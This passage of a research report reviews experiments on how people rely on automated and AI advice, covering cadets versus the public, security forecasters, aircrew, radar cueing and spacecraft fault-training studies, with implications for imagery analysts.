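The model predicts 16 per cent only at a score of 1.0, which nobody achieved. At 0.86, the highest score in the paper's summary table, it predicts about 19 per cent, almost the same as at the bottom of the scale. The data support a modest rise followed by a decline of uncertain size, and provide little evidence about real AI experts.

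The quiz also tested a narrow kind of knowledge. For one question, people had to tick every true statement about AI, such as that machine learning is a type of AI. For the other, they had to identify the main types, and the correct answer was "supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning". Someone could answer both correctly without knowing when an image classifier is likely to fail.

A bigger difficulty is that the curve includes switches from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants got an average of 53 per cent of answers right in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing. If their first answers in the main rounds were equally accurate, switching would have corrected a mistake in about 47 per cent of the cases where the advice contradicted them. A high switching rate is therefore not in itself over-reliance.

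An appendix reports a measure closer to good judgement, the share of switches that corrected an error. Among participants who had done badly in practice, this share rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. But the AI's right and wrong advice looked the same, so participants could choose better only by looking at the aircraft again or by knowing which of their first answers were guesses. AI knowledge does not obviously help with either. People with more AI background may simply have been more attentive or better at the task.

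Knowing about AI also may not make people better at judging their own performance. In a study described in Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, AI-literate people using ChatGPT overestimated their performance more than novices did.

### Cadets against the public

Kahn and colleagues ran the same aircraft task with 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the 2022 survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

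| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct (%) | 77 | 52 |
| AI background index | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Switched after advice, summary tables (%) | 14 | 23 |
| Switched after advice, main text (%) | 6.5 | 11.6 |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as share of all easier AI rounds (%) | 3.9 | 9.0 |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as share of wrong-advice rounds, adjusted (%) | 8.3 | 18.2 |
| "Rejected" right AI advice, as share of all easier AI rounds (%) | 44.4 | 45.1 |

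In both samples, the switching rates in the paper's summary tables are about twice those in the text, and the paper doesn't explain why. This would happen if the lower rates were calculated by counting switches in only half of the rounds, such as those with wrong advice, and dividing by the total number of rounds. In both sets of rates, the cadets switched about 40 per cent less often than the public.

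The rates of following wrong advice seem to differ for the same reason. Each person had five easier rounds, and four ninths of all rounds had AI advice, so we would expect about 1,560 easier rounds with advice for the public and 524 for the cadets. The paper's totals, 1,592 and 516, are close to these, so they must include rounds with right advice, when nobody could follow wrong advice. Counting only rounds with wrong advice roughly doubles the rates, to about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public. These are the better estimates, although the cadets' figure is based on only 20 errors.

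The rates of rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets and the public were equally averse to algorithms. If half of the rounds had correct advice, the paper's counts imply that both groups "rejected" it about 90 per cent of the time, but many of these people had probably already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

Cadets' first answers would have been right more often than the public's, so correct advice would have contradicted them less often. If first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, correct advice contradicted 23 per cent of the cadets' answers and 48 per cent of the public's. Cadets would then have rejected the correction about half of the time, and the public about four fifths of the time. These figures are very rough, but they suggest that the cadets may have made better use of correct advice as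 well as resisting wrong advice.

Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was said to be. On the lower set of rates, cadets switched 8.5 per cent of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent for one still in testing. The public's rates were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Paying attention to testing is sensible because well-tested systems are usually more reliable. In this experiment, though, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so following it could not have made anyone more accurate.

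### Training or task skill?

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presented the result as evidence that training works. Kahn and colleagues only suggest that the cadets' education made the difference, and write that they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all cadets about AI, and their knowledge scores were nearly twice the public's. But nobody assigned similar people to receive that education or go without it.

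Task skill alone could produce such a gap, because people with better evidence of their own have less reason to defer. The earlier signal detection model shows how large the gap could be if everyone believes the adviser is right 70 per cent of the time. Practice accuracy of 77 per cent corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5, and 52 per cent to about 0.1.

When the AI's advice is wrong, the ideal cadet would end up with the wrong answer in 43 per cent of rounds. They would have been wrong without the advice in 23 per cent, so it would mislead them in the other 20 per cent. The ideal member of the public is almost guessing and should adopt every piece of advice, so wrong advice would turn a right answer into a wrong one in 52 per cent of rounds. Wrong advice would therefore mislead cadets about 39 per cent as often as the public, even though both groups trusted the AI equally. In the survey, it misled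 cadets 46 per cent as often.

Both real groups switched much less than the ideal readers, and the close match depends on assuming that people believed the adviser was right 70 per cent of the time. If they believed it was right 60 per cent of the time, the ideal cadets would switch only 17 per cent as often as the ideal public, and at 80 per cent they would switch 67 per cent as often. In every case, skill makes a large difference to switching even when AI knowledge is the same.

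Kahn and colleagues adjusted their regression for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. The cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60 per cent lower than the public's (95 per cent confidence interval 19 to 81 per cent lower). Practice scores had no significant effect.

However, five practice rounds measure skill very poorly. Judging by the published averages and spreads, luck accounts for roughly three quarters of the variation in practice scores among the public and 60 per cent among the cadets. Adjusting for such a noisy score removes only part of the difference in skill, and the rest appears in the regression as an effect of being a cadet.

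In the larger survey, getting five practice rounds right rather than none was associated with about seven points less switching. Taken at face value, the cadets' 25-point advantage in practice would explain only about two of the nine points by which they switched less. But if luck accounts for three quarters of the variation in practice scores, the true effect of skill is about four times as large and would explain about seven of the nine points. A correction this large is unreliable, but the regression's adjustment for practice scores is too weak to rule out skill as the main cause.

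The same regression doesn't support AI knowledge as the cause, because AI background had no significant effect on following wrong advice, and the estimate pointed slightly towards more errors. A straight-line estimate could miss a curved relationship, but the curve in the earlier survey doesn't explain the result well either. With controls, predicted switching peaks at a score of 0.42, almost exactly the cadets' average of 0.41. The comparison is approximate because the cadet study weighted the index's three parts equally, unlike the earlier survey. On the earlier weights, the cadets would average about 0.39, which is still close to the peak, so the model would predict slightly more switching among them than among the public.

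The cadets also differed from the public sample in other ways. They were 72 per cent male, compared with 43 per cent of the public, and more of them had studied science or engineering. They all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries, and they could expect to use such systems in their careers. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, for a small amount of course credit. The cadet survey also took place three years later, after many more people had used AI tools. Kahn and colleagues argue, correctly, that the aircraft task doesn't become easier with time, but people's expectations of AI advice may have changed.

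People skilled at a task can be better at resisting wrong AI advice, even when AI courses are not the obvious difference between the groups being compared. *AI Knows Best? (2025)* compared tutors with online workers on tutoring decisions. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors answered wrongly 66 per cent of the time and online workers 75.5 per cent. Without AI suggestions, the two groups did not differ significantly.

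### Experiments that teach people about AI

An experimenter can separate AI knowledge from skill by teaching some people about AI and comparing them with similar people who were not taught. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, did this with 36 Estonian students in their final year of school. A randomly chosen group spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it, while the others read only a short introduction. Both groups then solved eight mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong.

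*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer course on 116 French pupils aged about 13 to 15. Some attended a two-hour workshop where they practised writing questions, or "prompts", for a chatbot and checking its answers. Two days later, all the pupils worked on science problems using a chatbot and suggested prompts, some of which left out important information and tended to produce poor answers. School timetables determined which classes attended the workshop, so the experiment was not randomised.

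| Accepted (%) | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Right ChatGPT answers (Puppart and Aru) | 80.9 | 63.2 |
| Wrong ChatGPT answers (Puppart and Aru) | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| Good prompts (Clerc and colleagues) | 79.2 | 74.4 |
| Poor prompts (Clerc and colleagues) | 66.7 | 51.5 |

The short text made students more sceptical but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rejected significantly more right answers, and the small fall in wrong answers accepted could easily be due to chance. With so few students, the true effect on accepting wrong answers could be anything from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of 13, so the text may still have helped students reject them.

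The workshop had better results. Pupils who attended accepted fewer poor prompts than the other pupils and almost as many good ones, although the difference between these two effects was not statistically significant. They were significantly better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. After accepting a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the other pupils. But 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, and those who took it may have been keener.

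Clerc and colleagues also found that pupils' self-reported familiarity with AI and trust in it did not reliably predict what they did. This is a reason for caution about the AI background index, which is based mostly on self-reports.

Telling people to be sceptical seems to do little. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), participants classified geometric shapes and decided whether pictures were real or AI-generated, using AI advice that got worse during the experiment. Some were told to question every piece of advice. According to a summary by TRR 318, the Paderborn research centre behind the study, this instruction hardly changed how people used the advice and tended to make their performance worse. These image tasks are closer to an imagery analyst's work than school exercises are.

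Professionals can still over-rely on AI after longer training. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course diagnosed six fictitious patients. They could consult ChatGPT, and were randomly assigned to receive either correct advice or advice with deliberate errors. NEJM Clinician reports that those given flawed advice scored significantly lower. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a talk announcement from the Saudi university KAUST, gives the difference as 14 percentage points, though it describes the comparison group as unassisted rather than correctly advised. Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

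The same announcement describes another randomised trial in which an AI course raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points. Physicians could achieve this large gain by making better use of correct advice while still following the AI's mistakes. Other randomised studies measure outcomes less closely related to over-reliance. In *Train Yourself as an LLM (2026)*, training raised scores on an AI literacy test from 51.4 to 55.2, but the study was about persuasion. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, by Ayre, Taba and colleagues, tested whether brief lessons changed people's intention to ask ChatGPT health questions, not whether they believed its wrong answers.

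Puppart and Aru cite two experiments in which short texts reduced over-reliance. Morrill and Noetel's five-minute text also reduced under-reliance, while Chiang and Yin's short warning told people that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. A specific warning like this tells people which outputs to check more carefully and which they can still trust. General lessons about AI's fallibility give no such guidance, and may lead analysts to reject correct and incorrect boxes alike.

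## Do military and intelligence professionals rely too much or too little?

In one forecasting experiment, US national-security professionals gave an algorithm's advice so little weight that the researchers thought it made their forecasts less accurate. Target-search experiments point to the opposite danger of relying too much on automation, because a cue can draw attention away from everything it does not mark. Only some of these experiments included serving professionals, and none gave the same professionals both forecasting and search tasks.

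### National-security professionals and forecasts

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, recruited 70 people who worked in US national security, mostly government employees and contractors, and 301 online workers. Everyone estimated a stranger's weight from a photograph and judged the probability of three events: Tesla delivering more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, a Western government imposing sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and Britain formally giving notice to leave the European Union before July 2017. After each estimate, they received advice and could revise their answer. The advice was identical for everyone, but some people read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

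The researchers measured "weight on advice", which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice. Someone who first says 40 per cent, sees advice of 20 per cent and settles on 30 has given it a weight of 0.5.

The professionals gave the advice much less weight than the online workers did, by about 0.6 standard deviations. Online workers gave it more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. The professionals discounted it heavily whether or not they thought so, which means they resisted advice in general rather than algorithms in particular. Greater knowledge probably doesn't fully explain this, because questions about a stranger's body weight and Tesla's deliveries were both outside their field.

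The evidence that discounting the advice made the professionals less accurate is weaker. When the advice supposedly came from an algorithm, the online workers' final forecasts were more accurate than the professionals', which Logg and colleagues attribute to the professionals' discounting. But they could score only three forecasts, and the advice was badly wrong about one of them. It put the chance of cyber sanctions at 12 per cent, and the sanctions came two days before the deadline.

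The Brier score, which measures a forecast's error from 0 (perfect) to 2 (certain and wrong), was 0.08 for the advice on Tesla, 0.42 for the advice on Britain and 1.55 for the advice on sanctions. The average was 0.68, worse than the 0.50 a person would have scored by answering "50 per cent" to all three questions. Ignoring this advice could have hurt the professionals only if their own first forecasts were even less accurate, or if they ignored it mainly where it was accurate. Comparing each person's accuracy before and after the advice would show whether that happened.

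One bad miss in three forecasts is weak evidence of the adviser's quality, though. The advice came from a forecasting tournament with thousands of participants, and giving it so little weight was probably a poor strategy, however these three events turned out.

### Aircrew choosing between a soldier and a drone

When aircrew attack ground targets near friendly troops, a soldier on the ground, called a controller, can guide the aircraft to the target. Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, made this controller compete with an AI. The participants, all men, were 37 military student pilots aged 20 to 28, who knew such missions only in theory, and 37 operational pilots and navigators aged 29 to 46, who had experience of real ones.

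In each of 64 trials, the controller and an autonomous drone each supplied an aerial image. Both images matched the target's description but showed different places. Each source was labelled 20, 50, 70 or 90 per cent reliable, and participants had five seconds to choose an image.

| Chose the controller's image (%) | Students | Operational aircrew |
|---|---|---|
| Controller had the higher reliability label | 76 | 89 |
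| Both had the same label | 60 | 71 |
| AI had the higher reliability label | 37 | 28 |

When the labels were equal, the operational aircrew clearly preferred the controller. The students' weaker preference could be due to chance (p = .07), and so could the difference between the groups (p = .08). Marchand and colleagues had predicted that the older, more experienced group would favour the AI.

Preferring one of two equally reliable sources does not reduce expected accuracy, so this result does not show harmful under-reliance. Expected accuracy falls when participants pick the source with the lower label, which they could do in the first and last rows of the table. Averaged across these rows, students did so on about 30 per cent of trials and operational aircrew on about 20 per cent. When the AI had the higher label, the aircrew followed it at least as readily as the students did, choosing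 it 72 per cent of the time compared with the students' 63 per cent.

The same two rows also give a second measure of preference for the human controller. Each source had the higher label on 24 trials, so someone with no preference would choose the controller half the time. Students chose him on 56.5 per cent of these trials and operational aircrew on 58.5 per cent, so both groups leaned slightly towards him. The aircrew differed mainly in following the labels more consistently. Marchand and colleagues suggest that squadron training and real missions may standardise how people respond.

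Age could also explain the differences, since everyone in the operational group was older than everyone in the student group. The aircrew may have had reason to prefer the controller because they knew the kind of mission such soldiers work on, whereas the drone belonged to a future combat system. Earlier studies disagree on the direction of the preference. Marchand and colleagues describe an experiment by Lyons and Stokes in which 40 people from an air base, averaging 36 years old, chose an automated aid more often as the risk rose. Pearson and colleagues found no significant preference among 126 students.

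### Boxes on radar images

Choosing between two advisers differs from judging a box on an image. An older US Air Force study comes closer, and it included images where every box was wrong. In *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997), 12 volunteers from Wright-Patterson Air Force Base looked for a Scud missile launcher in radar images. None had used radar operationally, but nine had taken part in earlier experiments with similar images.

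Every image contained the launcher, a truck that resembled it and a van. The volunteers saw 180 images once without boxes and once with four boxes drawn by a detection program. In a third of the images, all four boxes were on background. In another third, one box was on the launcher and one was on the truck. In the rest, the launcher, the truck and the van each had a box.

| Launcher correctly located (%) | Open ground | Beside a line of trees | Among scattered trees | Average |
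|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without boxes | 95 | 80 | 63 | 79 |
| With boxes, all images | 94 | 83 | 62 | 79 |
| All four boxes wrong | 100 | 61 | 51 | 71 |
| Launcher and truck boxed | 95 | 91 | 53 | 80 |
| All three vehicles boxed | 86 | 96 | 82 | 88 |

Overall, the boxes made no difference to accuracy. See and colleagues conclude that people did worse with entirely wrong boxes than with none, but they compare different sets of images. The 79 per cent accuracy without boxes is for all 180 images, whereas the 71 per cent with entirely wrong boxes is for only the 60 on which the program failed. Those 60 may have been harder for people as well.

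The averages are compatible with both readings. If the volunteers would have located 79 per cent of the launchers in every group of images without the boxes, wrong boxes lowered that figure by eight points and right boxes raised it by about five. If they would have located only 71 per cent in the images where the program failed, wrong boxes did no harm and right boxes helped by only about one point. On open ground, wrong boxes cannot have misled anyone, because all 12 people found the launcher every time.

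The effect on confidence is clearer, because it comes from the same people judging the same images. Average confidence rose from 4.1 to 4.4 on a six-point scale when the boxes were shown. Among scattered trees it rose from 3.1 to 3.8, while accuracy went from 63 to 62 per cent. An analyst who attaches a confidence level to each report could pass this unwarranted confidence on to a commander.

See and colleagues also review earlier experiments on cueing, but do not give the observers' occupations. In one by Jauer and colleagues (1986), observers designated the right radar target with a probability of 0.67, both without cues and with an aid that raised three false alarms per image. The probability rose to 0.90 with one false alarm and 0.93 with none. In another, by Fulkerson (1980), more than four false alarms per image distracted people, but they also found too few disconcerting. People can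 apparently distrust a detector because it makes so few errors, and better software would not remove that distrust.

A detector's reputation also affects how much people rely on it. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, Spain (2009) gave 115 people simulated radar images and advice from an aid that he presented as either an expert or a novice. The aid also gave a confidence level of 25, 50 or 75 per cent. The aid's presumed expertise and its confidence level both changed how much people trusted and followed the advice, particularly when the images were poor. People also raised more false alarms when the confidence level was higher and when the aid was presented as an expert.

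### Soldiers and the targets without a cue

While these results all concern whether people accept a cue, experiments at the University of Illinois looked at how a cue affects the rest of the search. Yeh and Wickens (2000), in *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, asked 16 military personnel to find targets camouflaged in simulated terrain. The participants also had to relate the terrain to other information. The researchers varied how reliable the cues were and had half the participants steer through the scene themselves.

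Yeh's dissertation on this kind of cueing, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), reports that cues helped people detect the targets they expected but drew attention away from unexpected ones. The reliability of the cues affected the size of this "attentional tunneling". The airport screeners who rejected a false frame and then missed a knife elsewhere in the bag made a similar error, but this one can occur even when the cue is correct. For example, a soldier may find the tank an arrow points to and still overlook something more dangerous beside it.

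In an earlier experiment of this type, eight military and eight civilian participants searched hilly terrain for tanks, soldiers, land mines and nuclear devices, with cues for half the targets. Groups of eight are large enough to reveal a strong effect of cueing that everyone shares, but they would reveal a difference between soldiers and civilians only if it were very large. These experiments therefore show that cues can narrow a search, but not whether military experience reduces the problem.

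A helmet display also differs from an analyst's screen because it lays symbols over the scene, where they can hide small objects, and the wearer is often doing something else at the same time. An analyst can re-examine a still image if the workload allows.

### Which mistake costs more?

Professionals can make mistakes by ignoring good advice or by accepting bad advice. In the earlier calculations for an expert and a novice, the balance between these mistakes depended on whether the analyst or the detector was better at the task. Which one is better can change from one kind of image to another, even for the same analyst. Suppose that an analyst reads clear optical images as well as that expert but cluttered radar images only as well as that novice, and that the detector is right 80 per cent of the time on both.

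Compared with ideal use of the detector, ignoring it would lower accuracy by three percentage points on the optical images and by 12 on the radar images. Copying it would lower accuracy by 12 points on the optical images and by one on the radar images. Habitual scepticism of the detector would therefore do much more harm on the radar images.

An analyst could therefore sensibly use the detector to confirm their own view on optical images and to form a view on radar images. However, the example overstates the detector's value, because clutter usually makes the software less accurate too, and the analyst and the software may then miss the same vehicles. It also leaves out the unexpected targets that an analyst might miss by looking only where the detector has drawn boxes.

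### Task, confidence or the chance to check

The results may be mixed because professionals resist advice about forecasts but follow marks on images. The order of events could also explain the contrast. The national-security professionals had already committed to an estimate when the advice arrived, as had the West Point cadets who rarely switched their answers, whereas the volunteers looking for the Scud launcher saw the boxes as soon as the image appeared. Images also do not always lead to over-reliance. The radiologists who read chest X-rays gave the AI's estimates too little weight, although they saw a probability rather than a box.

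People's confidence in their own judgement explains more of their reliance on automation. Spain describes experiments by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated orange-juice plant and chose between manual and automatic control. The best predictor of their choice was the difference between their trust in the automation and their confidence in doing the job by hand. Trust alone did not predict it. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues let 403 online participants choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. Eighty-eight per cent chose an algorithm's estimate when the alternative was another participant's, compared with 66 per cent when the alternative was their own.

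This fits the two groups of professionals well. The national-security staff had their own answers and gave little weight to any adviser. The aircrew were choosing between two outside sources, and they followed the reliability labels more closely than the students did. An analyst looking at a detection box on the screen is usually in the same position as the national-security staff, comparing the machine's detection with their own reading. The Scud experiment showed that confidence also depends partly on the aid, so a detector can make analysts more confident without giving them any better reason to be.

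Reliance also depends on whether people can check the machine. Spain points out that people who can see the raw data can judge whether the machine's diagnosis is valid, but when the data are missing or too hard to interpret, they have only its recommendation and their beliefs about it. That does not necessarily lead to over-reliance. The forecasters, who could not check what would happen, fell back on their own opinions, while the aircrew had two plausible images and five seconds, and relied on the labels. Spain's participants relied more on the aid's reputation when the radar images were poor.

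These results suggest that people rely on the evidence when they can check a detection, and otherwise on whichever they already trust more, their own judgment or the detector. When they can't check, confident professionals will tend to rely too little on a good detector, and unsure ones too much on a bad one. This is an inference across different people and tasks, because none of these experiments varied whether professionals could check.

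More information from the detector does not necessarily provide such a check. In an experiment by Entin, Entin and Serfaty (1996), which See and colleagues describe, people searched distorted scenes for target silhouettes, using a recognition program that found 90 per cent of the targets. One version of the program also listed the three closest matches for each object it marked. People did better with this version than with two simpler ones when the program's false-alarm rate was 10 per cent, but worse than with either when the rate was 40 per cent.

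## Does seeing a detector fail in training make people check more?

People who see an automated aid fail in training check it more afterwards, but mainly for the kind of failure they saw. In the clearest experiment on this, people who had seen the aid miss faults were much better at catching the next fault it missed, but no better at catching a wrong diagnosis. The participants were engineering students running a simulated spacecraft, so applying the result to imagery analysts is an inference.

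### How the experiments record checking

Bahner and colleagues had the students look after the air supply of a spacecraft cabin. Five subsystems keep oxygen, pressure, temperature and other values within range until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. An aid then raises an alarm, names the fault and lists the steps for repairing it. The students had to carry out those steps while logging a reading every minute and clicking an icon that appeared at unpredictable times.

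The aid can fail in two ways. It can miss a fault and raise no alarm, which is like leaving a vehicle unmarked. It can also raise an alarm but name the wrong fault, which is like putting a box in the wrong place, because the real problem is elsewhere.

Students could catch both kinds of failure by checking the cabin's own instruments. Each reading stayed hidden until a student clicked on it and disappeared again after ten seconds, so the computer recorded which readings each student had looked at. Bahner and colleagues measured checking while the aid was silent by counting the readings a student opened per minute in the two minutes before a fault. They measured checking of a diagnosis by calculating the share of the readings needed to verify it that the student opened before ordering a repair. A student who opened three of five needed readings would score 0.6.

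An imagery analyst has the whole picture on the screen, so a similar measure would need eye tracking or a record of where the analyst zoomed in.

All the students first learned to find and manage faults without the aid. The experimenters then warned them that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. Half the students then trained with an aid that missed two of ten faults, and the experimenters gave feedback after each 20-minute unit so that nobody overlooked the misses. The other half trained with an aid that handled all ten faults correctly.

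In the test that followed, the aid correctly handled the first nine of 14 faults. It then missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last. The experiment therefore compares a warning with a warning plus experience, and cannot show the effect of the warning alone.

### Misses taught people about misses

The results below come from 23 students, after the researchers excluded one who had not followed instructions. The two groups did not differ in how they handled diagnoses, so the last two rows give the average across both groups.

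| | Warned only | Warned and saw misses |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to catch the first missed fault in time (%) | 80 | 18 |
| Failed to catch the second missed fault in time (%) | 22 | 18 |
| Readings needed to verify a diagnosis that students opened (%) | 60 | 60 |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis (%) | 74 | 74 |

The gap at the first missed fault is too large to put down to chance, even in so small an experiment. The percentages imply that eight of ten students in the warned-only group failed to catch the fault, against two of 11 in the other group, which leaves two of the 23 students unaccounted for. If both were in the warned-only group and caught the fault, that group's figure would still be 67 per cent.

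The gap had almost disappeared by the second missed fault. The warned-only students seem to have learned about as much from one miss during the test as the others had from two misses in training. The advantage of the training was that students learned before a missed fault could do damage.

It is less clear how seeing misses in training helped students catch faults. Those who caught the first fault the detector missed had not checked the instruments significantly more often than those who didn't, so more frequent checking may not be the explanation. They may have looked at more useful readings or reacted faster to an odd one. With about 20 people, the comparison may also have been too small to detect a real difference in checking.

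The wrong diagnosis misled 17 of the 23 students, in almost equal numbers from the two groups. This is limited evidence that encountering misses doesn't help people catch wrong diagnoses. The wrong diagnosis came last, by which time the warned-only students had also encountered two misses, so the study compared people who had encountered two misses with people who had encountered four. The groups were also so small that the true difference could be as large as 35 percentage points in either direction.

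The first nine faults provide better evidence, because the aid had not yet failed anyone in the test. During these faults, students who had seen misses in training opened no more of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis than those who had not. Regardless of how the groups compare, about three quarters of people who had recently encountered at least two misses later accepted a wrong diagnosis.

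An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper (2006), which Bahner and colleagues summarise, found the reverse pattern. Its participants saw wrong diagnoses in training instead of misses. They later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only received a warning, but they did not look at the instruments more often when the aid gave no alert.

| Failure met in training | Checking of diagnoses | Checking while the aid is silent |
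|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses (2006) | More | No increase |
| Missed faults (2008) | No increase | More |

The researchers had not planned the 2006 comparison of checking while the detector was silent, and they treated it with caution. The 2008 experiment was designed to test the pattern, and its researchers predicted beforehand that misses would affect only the response to misses.

### Why the caution does not spread

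A person who kept separate records of the aid's misses and its wrong diagnoses would behave much as these students did. Laplace's rule of succession, used earlier to calculate the mammography system's expected accuracy, puts the chance that the aid will miss the next fault at 3/12, or 25 per cent, after two misses in ten faults. After none in ten, the chance is 1/12, or 8 per cent. So students who had seen misses had good reason to watch the instruments more closely.

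These students had learned almost nothing new about the aid's diagnoses. They had seen it name eight faults, all correctly, which gives a chance of 1/10 that the next diagnosis is wrong. Students in the other group had seen ten correct diagnoses, which gives a chance of 1/12. The difference is too small to justify much extra checking.

Bahner and colleagues see this precision as desirable because trusting each part of a system according to its own record is better than distrusting all of it. That is true when the two kinds of failure have separate causes, but in image detection they may share one. A detector trained on desert scenes may both miss white vehicles in snow and draw boxes around snowdrifts, so an analyst who discovers the missed vehicles should become more suspicious of the boxes too. People also don't always judge each part separately. Bahner and colleagues contrast their findings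 with an experiment by Muir and Moray (1996), in which distrust spread from one function of a system to another.

A later experiment with a similar plant simulation compared both kinds of training and left a week between training and test. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours with an aid that was fully reliable, prone to wrong diagnoses or prone to misses. In the test, everyone encountered both a wrong diagnosis and a miss. People who had trained with the miss-prone aid were very likely to be misled by the wrong diagnosis, as failure-specific learning predicts. Overall, wrong diagnoses also caused many more errors than misses did. Training gave the groups different levels of trust in the aid, but these differences disappeared during the three-hour test.

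The two kinds of error therefore seem to need different remedies. In Bahner's study, students who made one kind of error were no more likely to make the other.

### Can training prevent automation bias?

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. In these results, omission errors fell from 80 to 18 per cent, which contradicts the review's conclusion if it means that training makes no difference. The results are still consistent with the view that training cannot eliminate the bias, since two of the 11 students who had seen misses in training overlooked the next one, and most of the 11 followed the wrong diagnosis.

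Experience can also reduce commission errors, provided that people see the right kind of failure. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 engineering students with a newer version of the spacecraft simulation. All had been told that the aid was imperfect and that they should always cross-check its diagnoses. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, nine of the 44 students who had not seen it fail before followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen a wrong diagnosis at the start. The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only 11 errors in total and the difference was at the usual threshold of significance (exact test, p = .049).

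Some errors would remain even if training made everyone check everything. Five of those 11 students had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. When the researchers asked what they had seen, four of the five seemed not to have properly taken them in. About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis in Bahner's experiment had also opened all the relevant readings. Researchers who relied only on a log of clicks or eye movements would classify all these students as careful.

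Task skill should matter here because checking helps only people who can interpret what they find, but none of these experiments compared novices with experts. The trainee radiologists who accepted false marks on brain scans were already looking at the harmless loops the detector had marked, so training that made them look longer might not have helped. Besides seeing the detector fail, they would have needed an explanation of how a harmless loop differs from an aneurysm.

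The evidence on instructions is more limited. Eight of ten students who had only received a warning overlooked the first missed fault, so a general warning wasn't enough. But everyone in these experiments received a warning, and students without one might have done even worse. The content of the warning may matter too. People choosing between job applicants with a decision aid checked the aid more when they had information about its errors, but not when they were reminded of their responsibility for the decision. Specific warnings also seemed to work better than general ones in the experiments that taught people about AI.

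### The Patriot shootdowns

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues describe two incidents during the 2003 Iraq war in which the US Army's Patriot air-defence system misclassified coalition aircraft, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, a human operator approved the attack on a wrongly identified target. The first shootdown gave Patriot crews a reason to doubt the system's identifications before the second. But a crew that hears about another unit's mistake is like the students who received only a warning, and it is uncertain how much the second crew had heard. Kahn and colleagues blame Army guidance that made automatic operation the default, training built on rote drills, and confidence left over from the 1991 Gulf War. A Defense Science Board review also faulted the displays, software and protocols. The case shows that having a trained person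 approve each attack is not a reliable safeguard, but with so many causes and no comparison crew, it cannot show that failure training would have saved the aircraft.

Training people to doubt a system also has risks. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Navy's training for AEGIS, a similar air-defence system, stresses that parts of it can fail and that the crew is responsible for the decision. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown that the aircraft was civilian and climbing, but the crew reported that it was military and descending. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time and under extreme stress, so scepticism towards the system may have contributed little to the error. Still, an organisation that teaches its staff about a system's failures should also test whether they accept its correct outputs.

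### What imagery analysts would need to see

If people become cautious only about the kinds of failure they have seen, analysts need separate training examples of false marks, missed targets and misplaced marks. The spacecraft experiments included missed faults and wrong diagnoses, which resemble misplaced marks, but no false alarms, so the effect of practice with false marks on empty ground is still an inference.

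In ordinary work, analysts would learn mostly about false marks. Suppose that one image in 100 contains a vehicle and that the detector, as in the earlier calculations, marks 80 per cent of images with a vehicle and 20 per cent of those without. In 1,000 images, it would produce 198 false marks and miss two vehicles. Analysts would see the false marks, because each comes with a box to inspect, but they might never learn of the misses. After several years, they could be very good at rejecting wrong boxes and still check unmarked ground too little. Trainers would have to add images in which the detector misses a vehicle and reveal the misses afterwards, as the experimenters did with the missed faults.

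When a detector marks the wrong place, analysts also need to keep searching after they reject the box. Warnings and practice with feedback did not stop the airport screeners from overlooking knives outside a false frame. A useful exercise would show a box around a rock, with a launcher elsewhere in the picture, and include the launcher in the feedback. If the feedback covered only the box, an analyst who rejected it and stopped looking would wrongly conclude that they had missed nothing.

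However, too many planted failures would make analysts expect the detector to fail more often than it does. Suppose trainers leave half of the vehicles unmarked, but the real detector misses only one in five. If half of the images contain a vehicle, an unmarked image from the real detector is four times as likely to be empty as to contain one, but an unmarked training image is only 1.6 times as likely. The table shows the results for the novice and expert from the earlier calculations on 500 unmarked images, 100 of which contain a vehicle, if both make ideal use of the odds they have learned.

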